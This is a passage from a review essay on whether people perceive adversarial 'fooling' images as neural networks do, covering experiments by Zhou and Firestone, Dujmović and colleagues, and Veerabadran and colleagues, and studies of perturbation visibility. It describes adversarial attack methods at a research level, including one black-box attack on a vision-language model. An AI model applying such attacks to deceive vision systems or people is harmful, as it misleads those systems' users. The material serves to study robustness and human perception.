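Other images share a feature with the target class. The "computer keyboard" pattern contains repeating rectangles, which fit a keyboard but also many other things. Dujmović and colleagues suggest that people used such features to rule out labels and then made an educated guess among the rest. The spread of answers supports this, since for most images no single label stood out, and the network's label ranked ninth or tenth in popularity on average.

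The same numbers support Zhou and Firestone more strongly when compared with chance. If people's choices were unrelated to the network's, its label would rank about 24th or 25th on average and would be the most popular choice for one image in 48. In Experiment 3a, the network's label was the most popular choice for a quarter of the images and among the five most popular for 63%, compared with 10.4% by chance. People had a fair idea of the kind of label the network might give, but usually not of the exact one.

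### Doubts about the other images

The corner patches in Experiment 6 produced nearly as much agreement as Experiment 1, and agreement was above chance for every image. The attack's designers had already noticed that their patches sometimes look like miniature pictures of the target class, and the blog post makes the same observation about a fish and a milk jug. Participants who chose "milk can" may have recognized a small picture of one, so this result shows little about whether people respond to patterns that look meaningless.

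According to the blog post, people shown the altered digits answered "8" far more often than any other digit, whatever label the network had given. This habit alone would not raise the mean agreement if the network gave 8 about as often as any other digit. But it makes the high head count a poor guide to what people were doing, since many seem to have had a favourite answer for any distorted digit.

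With the static images, agreement rose over the eight trials, and Zhou and Firestone suggested that people were learning to read such images. According to the blog post, all eight images stayed available throughout, so people could also rule out those they had already chosen. That would explain the rise but not the overall result. Someone guessing at random, using each image once, would still match only one in eight on average. The post's own trend line starts at nearly a quarter, about twice the chance level. So people seem to have picked up something even in the static, quite possibly the small blob in the middle.

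### Looking like a thing and looking to be that thing

Zhou and Firestone do not claim that participants recognised bagels and robins. They think people probably could not have named the target class without a list of labels, and they accept that their task may have measured reasoning more than perception. They distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog, or a snakeskin shoe like a snake, without appearing to be one.

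People can say that a picture resembles a bagel without being one, but an image classifier can't, because its output covers only the labels it knows. Zhou and Firestone put their participants in the same position by making them choose a label. On this account, fooling images are strange partly because the network has no better label available, and it may choose "bagel" over "baseball" because of a resemblance that people can see too.

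This explains why the images seem absurd at first and reasonable once one knows the label, but it does less to explain the network's confidence. A person forced to label a golden blob might hesitate between "bagel", "pretzel" and a dozen other round golden things, as the spread of answers in Experiment 3 suggests. AlexNet chose one label out of 1,000 with almost complete certainty. Zhou and Firestone reply that networks pass their scores through a final step, called softmax, that can turn a modest lead into near certainty, and that applying the same step to people's votes could also produce high confidence. That could be so for images with a clear favourite. For most of the evolved patterns, though, people's favourite label differed from the network's, so softmax would have produced high confidence in a label the network did not choose.

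Firestone and the Bristol group agree that people were making educated guesses from visible features, but they disagree about what follows from this. Zhou and Firestone infer "at least some meaningful degree of similarity" between the features that people and networks use, or can use, to connect a picture with a label. Dujmović and colleagues answer that two systems can agree above chance even if they work in fundamentally different ways. Both can be right, because a shared preference for golden, round things when choosing "bagel" is a real overlap that two very different systems could have.

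### Knowable noise

Based on their findings, Zhou and Firestone proposed what they call the "knowable noise" conjecture. They predict that an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target class if three conditions hold. First, the noise must be visible to a physical sensor such as the eye. Second, the image must keep its effect after being rotated or rescaled, and must transfer to other systems. Third, the attacked system must recognise a wide range of images as accurately as people do.

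The prediction is plausible, given that attacking many networks at once can add a faint picture of the target class. But because the conjecture is worded with "tend", single exceptions can't refute it. Zhou and Firestone found three exceptions among the 48 images in their Experiment 1, where people preferred a random label to AlexNet's, and nobody had known in advance which three. A fair test would need images chosen for how well they transfer, regardless of how they look.

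The conjecture does not cover the best-known adversarial image, a photograph of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon after Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint perturbation. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in it, even in a forced choice. They argued that such images are a weaker challenge to the comparison between people and networks, because a slight rotation or change of size often restores the correct label, and because the limits of human eyesight might alone explain why people miss the pattern. Some of these perturbations are too small to change any pixel value that a monitor can display, so no participant could respond to them.

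All five image sets in the eight experiments have noise, texture or altered pixels that a person can plainly see, so the results leave open whether a barely noticeable perturbation can influence people's choices.

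## When the answer options and images are changed: five further experiments

In every experiment, Zhou and Firestone's participants had agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance. Dujmović and colleagues ran five online experiments, each with 200 participants, to test their idea that people had done this by ruling out some labels and guessing among the rest. If so, agreement should depend on which labels and images the experimenter picks.

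### Rival labels that share a feature

One of the evolved patterns shows a fluorescent orange curve, and a network labels it "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. If a participant has to choose between volcano, penguin, computer keyboard and chainlink fence, they will probably pick volcano because it is the only option that glows orange. The experimenter will then record agreement with the network. If the other three options are instead lighter, missile and table lamp, all four can give off an orange glow, so a participant who goes by the glow alone has to guess and will match the network one time in four.

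Dujmović and colleagues used the second set of options. They took ten of the 48 evolved patterns and gave every participant four labels per image, including the network's. For half the participants, the other three labels came at random from the set of 48. For the other half, the researchers searched ImageNet's 1,000 classes for labels that seemed to share a visible feature with the image. Participants picked the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when the researchers had selected them. The lower figure was close to the 25% expected by chance, but the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

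Two simple accounts could explain the 49.8%. People may have ruled out two of the three random labels on a typical image and guessed between the remaining two options, which gives 50%. Or they may have recognised the target class outright in a third of the images and guessed at random on the rest, which also gives 50%. Someone who recognises a volcano will choose "volcano" whatever the other options are, so under the second account agreement should have stayed near 50% with the rival labels. It fell to 28.5%, which allows for outright recognition of only about one image in twenty.

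The ten images were not unusually hard. Dujmović and colleagues drew them at random and then checked that none plainly showed its category the way the chainlink fence image does. Nine of the ten had counted as above chance by Zhou and Firestone's own method.

Zhou and Firestone's data from the task with 48 labels support the same conclusion. When the question was simply "What is this?", Dujmović and colleagues found that most people chose the network's label for only one image, the chainlink fence. People could rule out "monarch butterfly" for a pattern that the network had labelled "projector" without having any idea that it was meant to be a projector.

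### Were the options stacked?

In his review, Firestone objected that the researchers, who have human visual systems too, chose the rival labels that looked right to them and then found that other people agreed. He called this almost a form of "double-dipping". He added that Zhou and Firestone's Experiment 2 had already shown that people agree with the network less when the rival labels are closer. They had never claimed that people would rank the network's label first among all 1,000, and agreement stayed above chance even with the hardest rivals.

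Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged this risk. They had tried to limit it by leaving out options with related meanings, so "acoustic guitar", for example, was not offered for the electric guitar. They also said they were not claiming that agreement would be close to chance if people could see all 1,000 labels. They considered the drop in agreement important because, in their view, it shows that people could not single out one category in images that the network classified with near certainty.

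That reply is convincing. It is easy to make a task hard, but this method would not work with a clear picture. People shown a photograph of an erupting volcano would not start calling it a table lamp because "table lamp" had replaced "penguin" in the list. The experiment did not include photographs, but they are very unlikely to have produced the same drop as the patterns. The drop therefore shows that whatever people saw in the images fitted several categories about equally well.

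The figure of 28.5% deserves less weight because it partly reflects how well the researchers searched for rival labels. Anyone who can search 1,000 labels for the three best rivals will find good ones for almost any vague pattern. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how much people and networks agree in general. If people could choose from all 1,000 labels, chance would be 0.1%, and they could match the network far less than 28.5% of the time and still do many times better than chance.

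The exchange also concerned the meaning of "superficial". Firestone said that he and Zhou had always thought people were making educated guesses from superficial features. The Bristol group pointed out that the 2019 paper concludes from its Experiment 2 that people can appreciate "deeper features". In practice, Dujmović and colleagues call a feature superficial when it fits many categories, as a colour or a curve does. Human vision may well rely on such features all the time, but the experiment shows that in these patterns they were rarely enough to identify an object.

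### A different image for the same label

People had agreed with the network much more about some labels than others. One explanation is that networks learn a few categories, such as chainlink fences, much as people do. If so, people should agree with the network about equally often on any fooling image for one of those categories.

Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each category. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people to pick which of the five looked most like the category, such as a computer keyboard or a penguin, and which looked least like it. The 200 participants in the main experiment then saw either the ten most-like or the ten least-like images, each with the network's label and three random labels.

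Agreement was far above the chance level of 25% for the most-like images and significantly below it for the least-like ones, although the network was equally confident about both. In their reply to the reviewers, Dujmović and colleagues give the example of two patterns labelled "tile roof". Agreement was 75% for the pattern in the first experiment when the alternative answers were random labels, and about 17% for the other pattern.

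If the least-like images had meant nothing to people, blind guessing would have produced 25% agreement with the network. Agreement was below that, so people must have seen something in the images that made the other labels look better than the network's.

The selection problem is worse here than with the labels. If 100 people say that an image looks less like a penguin than four others do, it is unsurprising that a second group rarely calls it a penguin. In an earlier version, Dujmović and colleagues had picked the images themselves. Reviewers questioned this, so the researchers surveyed the 100 people. The survey removed the researchers' own taste from the choice, but the chosen images were still the least convincing of each set of five.

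Firestone argued that he and Zhou had expected this result, since they had written that attacks might always produce a mix of images that people can and cannot decipher. He and Zhou had also used the images that Nguyen and colleagues printed, without choosing among them, although someone had decided which of the five to print. Dujmović and colleagues answered that the choice of images affects the result, no matter whose choice was better, so agreement about one "tile roof" does not mean that people and the network share an idea of tile roofs.

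*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) suggests, as a thought experiment, that one could assemble a test set of adversarial images and slightly unusual viewpoints on which networks score 0% while people do almost as well as usual. One could also pick distorted pictures on which people do badly and networks do very well. Either set would prove that people and networks differ, but because the images were selected, it wouldn't show how much they differ on a typical picture.

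The least-like images are evidence of the same kind. They show that the network can label an image "tile roof" without the features that people look for, but not that it ignores those features. It might respond to visible rows of tiles in one image and to something people can't interpret in another. The experimenters would have had to include the middle three images from each set of five to find out what the evolution process usually produces.

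### Digits, static and a lesser panda

The first two experiments used regular patterns evolved to fool a network trained on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues had also evolved images against a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used two methods for each network, direct and indirect encoding. Direct encoding alters pixels individually and produces images that look like static. Indirect encoding produces images with edges and other regular features that often repeat.

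Dujmović and colleagues tested all four combinations, with ten images of each kind and ten labels to choose from, so chance was 10%. They excluded two people who took less than half a second on average to answer. Agreement was about 26% for the ImageNet images and close to chance for the digits. It was higher for regular patterns than for static. In their reply, they report that agreement for the digit images was 13.5% for regular patterns, which was significantly above chance, and 10.4% for static, which was not.

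In a 2019 conference paper by Dujmović and colleagues, agreement again varied widely between images, from 5% to 59% for regular ImageNet patterns and from 3% to 53% for static-like ones. Participants' confidence ratings were far below the networks' average of 99.6%.

Firestone took the 13.5% agreement as support for his view, since the Bristol group had thought the digit images "completely uninterpretable" and people had still beaten chance. Dujmović and colleagues replied that people favoured certain digits, answering "0" on 16.8% of trials and "1" on 14.3%. Once the researchers allowed for this preference, agreement on the remaining 16 of 20 images was 10.2%, or "exact chance".

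That correction seems to favour their side too much. If they corrected for the habit by dropping the images labelled 0 and 1, as seems likely from the numbers, then 10% is the wrong chance level for the remaining images. People who give 31% of their answers to two digits have only 69% left for the other eight, or about 8.6% each, so 10.2% is still slightly above chance. Either way, the effect is tiny and is little evidence of common ground between people and digit networks.

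The digit results are less clearly evidence against Zhou and Firestone. Their conjecture about which attacks produce images that people can decipher applies only to systems that recognise a wide range of images about as well as people do, and a network that recognises only ten digits is not such a system. Firestone also remarked that few researchers treat digit networks as models of human vision. The experiment does show that agreement on ImageNet patterns does not extend to fooling images in general.

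The ImageNet label "lesser panda" caused a separate dispute. Participants were reluctant to apply it to a certain image, and Firestone suspected that they did not know the animal, which most people call a red panda. He predicted that "red panda" would have done better, because the image has a red patch in the middle. Dujmović and colleagues replied that familiar labels such as "cheetah" and "stopwatch" had also done poorly. They added that if the word "red" would have led more people to choose the label, that would be a perfect example of people guessing from a superficial feature.

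### Noise that meant nothing to anyone

For the fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made their own images instead of using existing ones. They began with an image of random pixels and repeatedly adjusted it along the gradient towards a target class until the network classified it as that class with more than 99% confidence. They did this for two ImageNet networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, and the resulting images look like static.

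Each trial showed five photographs of the target class and three static images, and the participant had to say which static image contained the object. Participants did no better than chance, which was one in three, with either network's images. Agreement was not significantly above chance for any image. In Zhou and Firestone's study, people had done better than chance on the evolved static, but many of those images had a visible blob near the middle.

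Firestone called this the most interesting part of the paper and accepted that people were at chance. He suggested that the limits of human eyesight might explain this. He thought the Bristol group had rightly rejected that explanation for the regular patterns but had not ruled it out for static.

The other reviewers raised a harder problem. If two copies of AlexNet, trained on separate pictures of the same classes, also labeled these images differently, nobody would conclude that the copies process images in fundamentally different ways. Chance performance by people would then mean very little. The reviewers asked how well ResNet-18 could identify the images made for AlexNet, but the authors responded with a new experiment on different images.

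There is good reason to think that other networks would also have failed on the static images. Liu and colleagues found that targeted attacks on one ImageNet network almost never make another network give the target label. They used perturbed photographs, so the comparison is indirect, but the static images were also made by targeted attacks on one network at a time. People's chance performance on these images shows that a network can classify an image with high confidence when people see nothing in it, but it does not yet show that people differ from other networks.

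### Images that fool nearly every network

The fifth experiment addressed that problem. Nguyen sent the Bristol group 10,000 evolved images from ten runs of the program. The group selected 20 that at least nine out of ten ImageNet networks put in the same category, with a median confidence of about 93%. Dujmović and colleagues reasoned that if people and networks share important features, images that work on almost every network should have the best chance of working on people.

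The design followed the first experiment, with four labels per image and two groups of 100 participants. To find rival labels, the researchers asked 20 other people to suggest three labels for each image and used the answers to guide their choice of ImageNet classes. With random labels, participants' agreement with the networks was well above chance and similar to that in the first experiment, but with the rival labels it was significantly below chance. Participants agreed with one another more than they agreed with the networks.

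Dujmović and colleagues report that two randomly chosen networks agreed on more than 90% of these images, while a random network and a random participant agreed on only about 10%. The second number is hard to reconcile with their significance test. If participants' scores varied about as much as in the first experiment, the test implies that participants chose the networks' label on roughly 21% of trials. The finding would still hold at 21%, since chance was 25%, but the gap would be smaller.

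The score below chance is also less surprising than it sounds, because the three rival labels were based on people's own descriptions of the images. It would have been surprising if participants had preferred the network's label to those. This objection does not apply to the group with random labels. That group agreed with the networks about as often as people had on images that were not selected for transfer, which suggests that transfer between networks did not make people more likely to agree with them.

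Before settling on the 20 images, Dujmović removed any candidates that looked like their category. This makes sense if the aim is to study adversarial images. But Zhou and Firestone conjectured that attacks whose images transfer widely tend to produce images that people can recognise, and the check removed exactly those images. The paper does not report how many were removed, so the experiment cannot show how often an image that fools nearly every network also looks like its category to a person.

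The ten networks were also all convolutional and all trained on ImageNet, whereas people learn to see from quite different visual experience. The reviewers had suggested comparing networks trained on separate collections of images. Dujmović and colleagues called this a good idea and added to the paper that different visual experience might explain some of the disagreement. That concession is sensible, but it is in tension with their conclusion that people and current networks process these images in "fundamentally different ways", because better training images might remove part of the difference.

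*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* also reports that people agreed with each other more than networks agreed with them, this time on other images, which were optimised to make pairs of robust networks disagree. Participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, while 17 other robust networks agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average.

### Possible or typical

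Much of the published exchange concerns two different claims about fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that it is possible to produce images that people find totally unrecognisable but networks label with near certainty. As Dujmović and colleagues point out, this claim requires only that some such images exist, and Nguyen and colleagues also noted that other fooling images are recognisable once one knows the label. The claim holds, because the fourth experiment provides many examples of unrecognisable images.

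Zhou and Firestone were interested in what attacks usually produce. Firestone quoted a letter in which Nguyen granted that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement. Firestone argued that the new experiments do not contradict a tendency for attacks to produce images that people can partly decipher. He is right about evolved ImageNet patterns with random labels, since the Bristol group's own participants agreed with the network about twice as often as chance in their first experiment.

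The reviewers also wondered whether fooling images might be rare cases in which two otherwise similar systems differ. Dujmović and colleagues thought they were not, because attackers can make countless fooling images for any class, by many methods and against many network designs. But this does not show that such images matter for everyday vision, since an attacker has to search for them and they may never appear among ordinary photographs.

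*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that people tend to assume an AI system makes decisions the way they do. That fits Zhou and Firestone's finding that people gave nearly the same answers without the story about the machine, and it suggests that people doing their task show little special insight into networks.

In *When will AI misclassify?*, Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) ran five experiments to test whether untrained people can predict when and how networks misclassify natural photographs. These photographs avoid the objection that the images are artificial oddities, and they show real objects, which give people far more to reason from than a golden blob or a field of static.

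Other evidence suggests that people are less resistant to adversarial attacks than the fourth experiment implies. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks on networks often lead people to misclassify the images too, and contrasts this with Elsayed and colleagues, who found that people with enough time were mostly unaffected. But these images are perturbed pictures of real objects, so people may have misclassified them only because the attack degraded the pictures.

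## Small perturbations with unlimited viewing time

A perturbation that shifts no pixel value by more than 2 might influence a choice between two nearly identical pictures of an omelette, even though it will not make anyone mistake the omelette for a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues based Experiments 2 to 5 of their 2023 paper on this idea. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named class, such as "cat". The versions differed only in their perturbations, so any consistent preference had to come from those.

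Participants could look for as long as they liked, and ε ranged from 2 to 16 instead of being fixed at 32 as in the flash experiment. The brief viewing time and fixed ε had made that experiment hard to interpret.

### How the experiments ran

The team recruited about 100 people per condition from an online rating platform. Participants read a question above two pictures, such as which one looked more cat-like, and pressed one key for left and another for right. Each person completed 104 trials. Eight of these were catch trials with an obvious answer, such as an unperturbed picture of a dog next to a picture of a cat. One mistake on a catch trial ended the task and removed the person's data, except in Experiment 4, where it took two.

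The researchers asked participants to use their own perceptual judgement, but also told them that their answers would be compared with a machine's. Some participants may therefore have tried to guess the machine's answers. This probably made little difference. Zhou and Firestone got almost the same answers with and without a story about a machine, and participants in this study could only guess correctly by finding something in the picture.

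The team made the perturbations by attacking six ImageNet networks at once. Participants would view the images on different screens, from different distances and angles, so at each step of the attack the program rotated the picture by up to 30 degrees, shrank it to as little as half its width, and shifted it by up to a quarter of its width. The perturbation had to work on average across these changes.

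That precaution makes the perturbations more like the noise that people should be able to interpret under Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture. Even if people respond to these perturbations, they may not respond to every perturbation that fools a network.

### Three ways to pair the pictures

| Experiment | What the photograph shows | The two versions | Participants | Bias above 50%, all strengths together (95% confidence interval) |
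|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The target class, e.g. a cat | More "cat" and less "cat" | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Something else | Towards "cat", and the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Something else | Towards "cat" and towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Participants in Experiment 2 were asked the most natural question, which of two cat pictures looks more like a cat. But a perturbation could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture, and less cat-like by blurring it. People would then choose the clearer picture, and their choices would not be evidence of an effect specific to cats.

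Sharpening is a less likely explanation in Experiment 3, because sharpening an omelette doesn't make it look more like a cat. But the unflipped version looks more distorted than its flipped control, and a participant who sees no cat in either picture might choose the one that looks less like an omelette. In a control experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues found that distortion did not explain people's choices.

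Experiment 4 deals with both problems by using two questions for the same pair of pictures. In some blocks of trials, participants chose the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. Suppose someone prefers the cat-targeted version for a reason unrelated to the question, such as its sharpness, and picks it 70% of the time. This person's choices match the perturbation 70% of the time when the question is about cats, but only 30% of the time when it is about trucks. The average is 50%, which is chance, so a bias can appear only if people's answers change with the question, as they did in this experiment.

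The drawback is that the question is strange. Few people have a view on which of two omelettes looks more like a truck, and participants may have understood the task in different ways. That would make the answers noisier but would not push them towards the correct target.

The choice of targets is another limitation. The four pairs were sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock, each an animal and a manufactured object. Someone who noticed only that one version had a slightly furrier texture, or fewer straight lines, could do well on both questions without picking up anything specific to cats. Experiment 3 makes this less likely to be the full explanation, since mirroring a furry texture leaves it furry. But no pair in Experiment 4 set one animal against another, so people may have picked up nothing more specific than "animal".

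The team also checked some simpler explanations. The effect in Experiment 4 did not appear to come from a few very effective pictures, because the bias varied across pictures in roughly the bell-shaped pattern one would expect without such outliers. People were not detectably more sensitive to conspicuous perturbations, such as a texture in a clear sky, than to less conspicuous ones. Participants also made few errors when they had to say what a single perturbed picture showed, even at ε = 16, so the perturbations generally had not changed what people recognized in the pictures.

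### From ε = 2 to ε = 16

The bias appeared for all four targets or target pairs in each of the three experiments, though it was stronger for some than others. It also grew with ε in all three experiments, as the hypothesis of weaker human sensitivity predicts.

Even at the lowest strength, ε = 2, the bias was statistically reliable in every experiment. In Experiment 4, people chose the picture that matched the question on 52% of trials, while a network outside the attacked ensemble did so on 85.3%. Since the bias averaged about six percentage points over all four strengths, it must have averaged roughly seven over the three higher ones.

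In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the paper's authors, showed the audience an ε = 2 pair and asked which picture looked more like a cat. He estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the cat-targeted one, a split of roughly 60 to 40. That is a much larger effect than the "2 to 3%" bias he then reported from the experiment. A single pair picked for a talk can easily have a larger effect than the average pair, and seeing each other's hands could influence how people vote.

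### Why the samples had to be large

A bias of two points is hard to tell apart from luck. For an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 52%, using the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent trials must be about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02]² ≈ 4,900.

The 0.02 is the gap between 52% and chance. The 0.5 and the square root are the standard deviations of a single answer at 50% and at 52%. The 1.96 sets the significance level, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detecting the effect. An experiment with half as many trials would miss the effect about half the time.

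Excluding catch trials, each participant answered 96 questions. If the team divided these evenly among the four strengths, each person gave 24 answers at ε = 2. Reaching 4,900 answers would then take just over 200 people, and slightly more because one person's answers are not fully independent. Experiment 4 had nearly twice that many, so it was large enough to find the effect. A laboratory study with 20 or 30 participants and the same number of trials each would probably have missed it.

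One person's score is weak evidence of whether the perturbation affected them. Someone with a true 52% chance of matching the perturbation on each trial would match it on 12.5 of 24 trials on average, compared with 12 for someone unaffected. The effect size reported for ε = 2 implies that participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and chance alone would produce about 10. The results are therefore consistent with either a slight bias in nearly everyone or a larger bias in a minority.

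### Did the same pictures work on people and networks?

If people and networks respond to the same signal, pictures that strongly sway a network should also tend to sway people. Veerabadran and colleagues compared the human bias for each picture with the bias of a network they had not used in the attack. The rank correlations were statistically significant but weak, at 0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4, where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones.

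Measurement noise is probably part of the reason. Each correlation covered 1,536 items, with about 24 human answers per item. The measured share for an item therefore has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is larger than the average bias. Even if people and the network ranked the pictures in exactly the same order, the measured correlation would be well below 1.

The correlations may also be inflated by pooling. The calculation probably combined all values of ε, since 1,536 equals 96 photographs for each of four classes at each of four strengths. Stronger perturbations have more effect on both people and networks, which produces some correlation even if different photographs work best on each at a given strength. A separate correlation for each ε would better test whether the same photographs work best on both.

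Some evidence suggests that the differences between pictures are real. In a later variant of Experiment 4, some pictures influenced several non-overlapping groups of people, though to varying degrees.

### Convolutional and self-attention networks

The team used self-attention networks to test whether people respond to the perturbations because convolutional networks borrow part of their layout from the visual system. Self-attention networks divide a picture into patches and let each patch draw on information from every other, however far apart they are. Engineers first developed this design for language, with words instead of patches, and did not model it on the brain.

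The researchers built one ensemble of two convolutional networks and another of two self-attention networks. They trained both on the same images, first from a large in-house Google collection and then from ImageNet. The ensembles were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3% for the convolutional ensemble and 86.6% for the self-attention ensemble.

In a variant of Experiment 4, perturbations from both the convolutional and the self-attention ensembles biased people in the expected direction. People's choices matched the target on 51.5% of trials with the convolutional perturbations and 52.5% with the self-attention ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). Both figures are lower than in the main version of Experiment 4, perhaps because an attack on two networks transfers less well than an attack on six.

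Experiment 5 directly compared the convolutional and self-attention ensembles. It showed 396 participants pairs of images made from the same photograph, one perturbed with each ensemble, both toward the same target at ε = 16. When asked which image looked more like the target, such as a cat, participants chose the self-attention version 60% to 63% of the time.

It is odd that a difference of one point in separate tests became a preference of more than ten points in direct comparison. The strength of the perturbations in Experiment 5 may have enlarged a real difference. But Experiment 5 also doesn't control for a general liking for more conspicuous perturbations. The two ensembles may produce perturbations that are unequally noticeable at the same ε, and participants answered only one question about each pair. In the variant of Experiment 4, such a liking would cancel out because both pictures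 in a pair came from the same ensemble and the question changed.

It would have helped to also ask people which of two cat-targeted omelettes looked more like a truck. If they still chose the self-attention version, their preference would have little to do with cats. The team found no credible difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets of pictures, but other visible differences could still explain the preference, including one that the team measured.

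The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and these often lined up with edges already in the photograph. Veerabadran and colleagues smoothed each perturbation to remove speckle, ran a standard edge detector on it, and counted the short pieces of edge that remained. The greater the difference in edge count within a pair, the more people tended to prefer the version with more edges. The correlation was only 0.16, so edge count explains very little of the variation between pairs.

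The researchers favour the explanation that self-attention networks represent images more as people do because they rely more on shape than convolutional networks do. On a test in which an object's shape and texture suggest different answers, their self-attention ensemble went by shape 46.9% of the time and the convolutional one 41.7%. This small difference is consistent with the explanation, but both ensembles still went by texture more often. The finding about edges also fits, but it would fit a general preference for pictures with clearer lines as well.

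### What people and networks might share

Veerabadran and colleagues argue that a shared layout cannot be the main reason networks predict human choices, because perturbations from two very different kinds of network both affected those choices. They conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle, higher-order statistics of natural images.

The low-order statistics of an image are simple totals and averages. *Objective Neural Markers of Identity Familiarization via Passive Exposure* explains that natural scenes have typical distributions of brightness and contrast and a typical balance between coarse and fine detail, and that early stages of the visual system are well matched to them. Higher-order statistics describe relations among many pixels at once, such as the tendency of an edge to continue in the same direction or of a certain texture to appear beside a certain outline.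 Both a network trained on a million photographs and a person with years of visual experience can learn many of these regularities.

The best support for this conclusion comes from Experiment 3, where the two perturbations had almost the same low-order and higher-order statistics and differed only in how they fitted the photograph. People preferred the unflipped version, so they must have been responding to the combination of perturbation and picture rather than to the overall brightness or roughness of the noise.

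However, "higher-order statistics" is a broad term that covers both the faint outline of an ear and regularities that nobody could put into words. If people were responding to faint ears, the result would be ordinary recognition at low contrast. It would be much more surprising if people and networks shared a sensitivity to patterns that look meaningless even when magnified.

A perturbation that looks like meaningless noise can contain a recognisable picture. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* showed people magnified perturbations without the photographs and asked them to pick one of 20 classes. They named the class of the missing photograph far more often than the 5% expected by chance, and did better than a network. People might also pick up such a picture when it is too faint to describe. The test doesn't show that a perturbation towards "cat"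 contains a visible cat, because people identified the photograph's original class, not an attacker's target.

The conclusion also rests on ruling out other explanations, since the team did not change any particular statistic and measure the effect. The two kinds of network shared both their pictures and the task of sorting photographs into categories that people had chosen, so either the images or the labels could explain the agreement with human participants. Perturbations computed on networks trained without labels, or on very different pictures, would help separate these possibilities.

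*The visibility of Eidolon distortions in things and stuff* measured the influence of image statistics more directly, by testing how easily people notice a type of distortion that scrambles an image locally. The distortions were harder to detect in pictures with a lot of texture, and of the measures compared, a set of texture statistics best predicted when people would see them. Human vision is evidently sensitive to such statistics, but noticing that a picture has changed is different from judging that it looks more like a cat.

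### Being influenced and noticing

In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report that participants in the paired experiments typically said their choices felt arbitrary, but point out that people often use signals too weak to feel confident about or even be aware of. On this account, a participant sees a vase of flowers while some of their brain activity reflects a slight resemblance to a cat.

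This does not necessarily mean that the perturbation was invisible. When asked whether either of two pictures looks odd, people often say yes only if they are fairly sure, so a forced choice between the pictures can reveal signals they would not report. A perturbation is also easier to detect when two versions are shown side by side than when one picture is shown alone.

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they could see perturbations. Their attack targets vision-language models, which answer questions about images. At ε = 16, it succeeded on GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, in 60% of cases, as judged by another model. Participants saw 25 perturbed and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each as perturbed or clean. They correctly labelled 42% of the perturbed images at ε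 = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8.

The paper emphasises that 58% of the perturbed images passed the human check at ε = 16, but participants wrongly flagged only 2% of the clean images at that strength and about 7% at ε = 8. So they could often tell the two kinds apart, and were right on 70% of all images at ε = 16 and 60% at ε = 8, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also cautious, calling only 22% of the images perturbed at ε = 16 although half of them were. If they had been more willing to call images perturbed, they would have caught more of the perturbed ones but also wrongly flagged more clean ones.

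*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for this kind of study, tries to reduce the problem by replacing the yes-or-no answer with a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". Participants can then report a faint suspicion without having to call the picture altered.

How noticeable a perturbation is depends on the attack as well as on ε. In a second test by Zhao and colleagues, ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at ε = 16, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only 30% of those from another. Because they had to pick exactly half the images, these percentages measure only how noticeable the attacks were relative to each other, and people may also have seen perturbations in images they didn't pick.

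Results from other studies also vary a good deal:

- At ε = 4, participants in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) could not detect noise in photographs of faces better than chance.
- *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. People did poorly at the low strengths but so much better at ε = 8 that the paper considers such attacks possibly too easy to notice to count as successful.
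- In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a panel of six election security experts looked at physical copies of perturbed ballot images and decided by majority vote that ε = 16 was still "imperceivable".

These studies used different attacks, pictures and ways of asking, so they do not give a single threshold. They suggest that most people would miss an ε = 2 perturbation in a single photograph, and that many would see something at ε = 16 on a screen. The higher strengths in the paired experiments were therefore probably visible to some participants, so the results at ε = 2 are the best evidence that perturbations can influence people who do not notice them. That evidence would be stronger if the paired experiments had also tested whether the same participants could see the perturbations in the same pictures.

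Engineers often use a formula instead of human judgement to decide whether a perturbation is visible. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* treats its ε = 2 images as imperceptible because they pass two thresholds of image quality, one of them a signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels. But changing every pixel value by the full 2 units would still give a ratio of about 42 decibels, so every ε = 2 perturbation passes that test, whatever it looks like. *RAID* (2025), a collection of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, is more careful, reporting how far its images at ε = 8, 16 and 32 differ from the originals without calling any of them imperceptible. The paired experiments found a bias at ε = 2, so passing a visibility threshold does not guarantee that a perturbation has no effect on people.

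### Could perturbations sway impressions?

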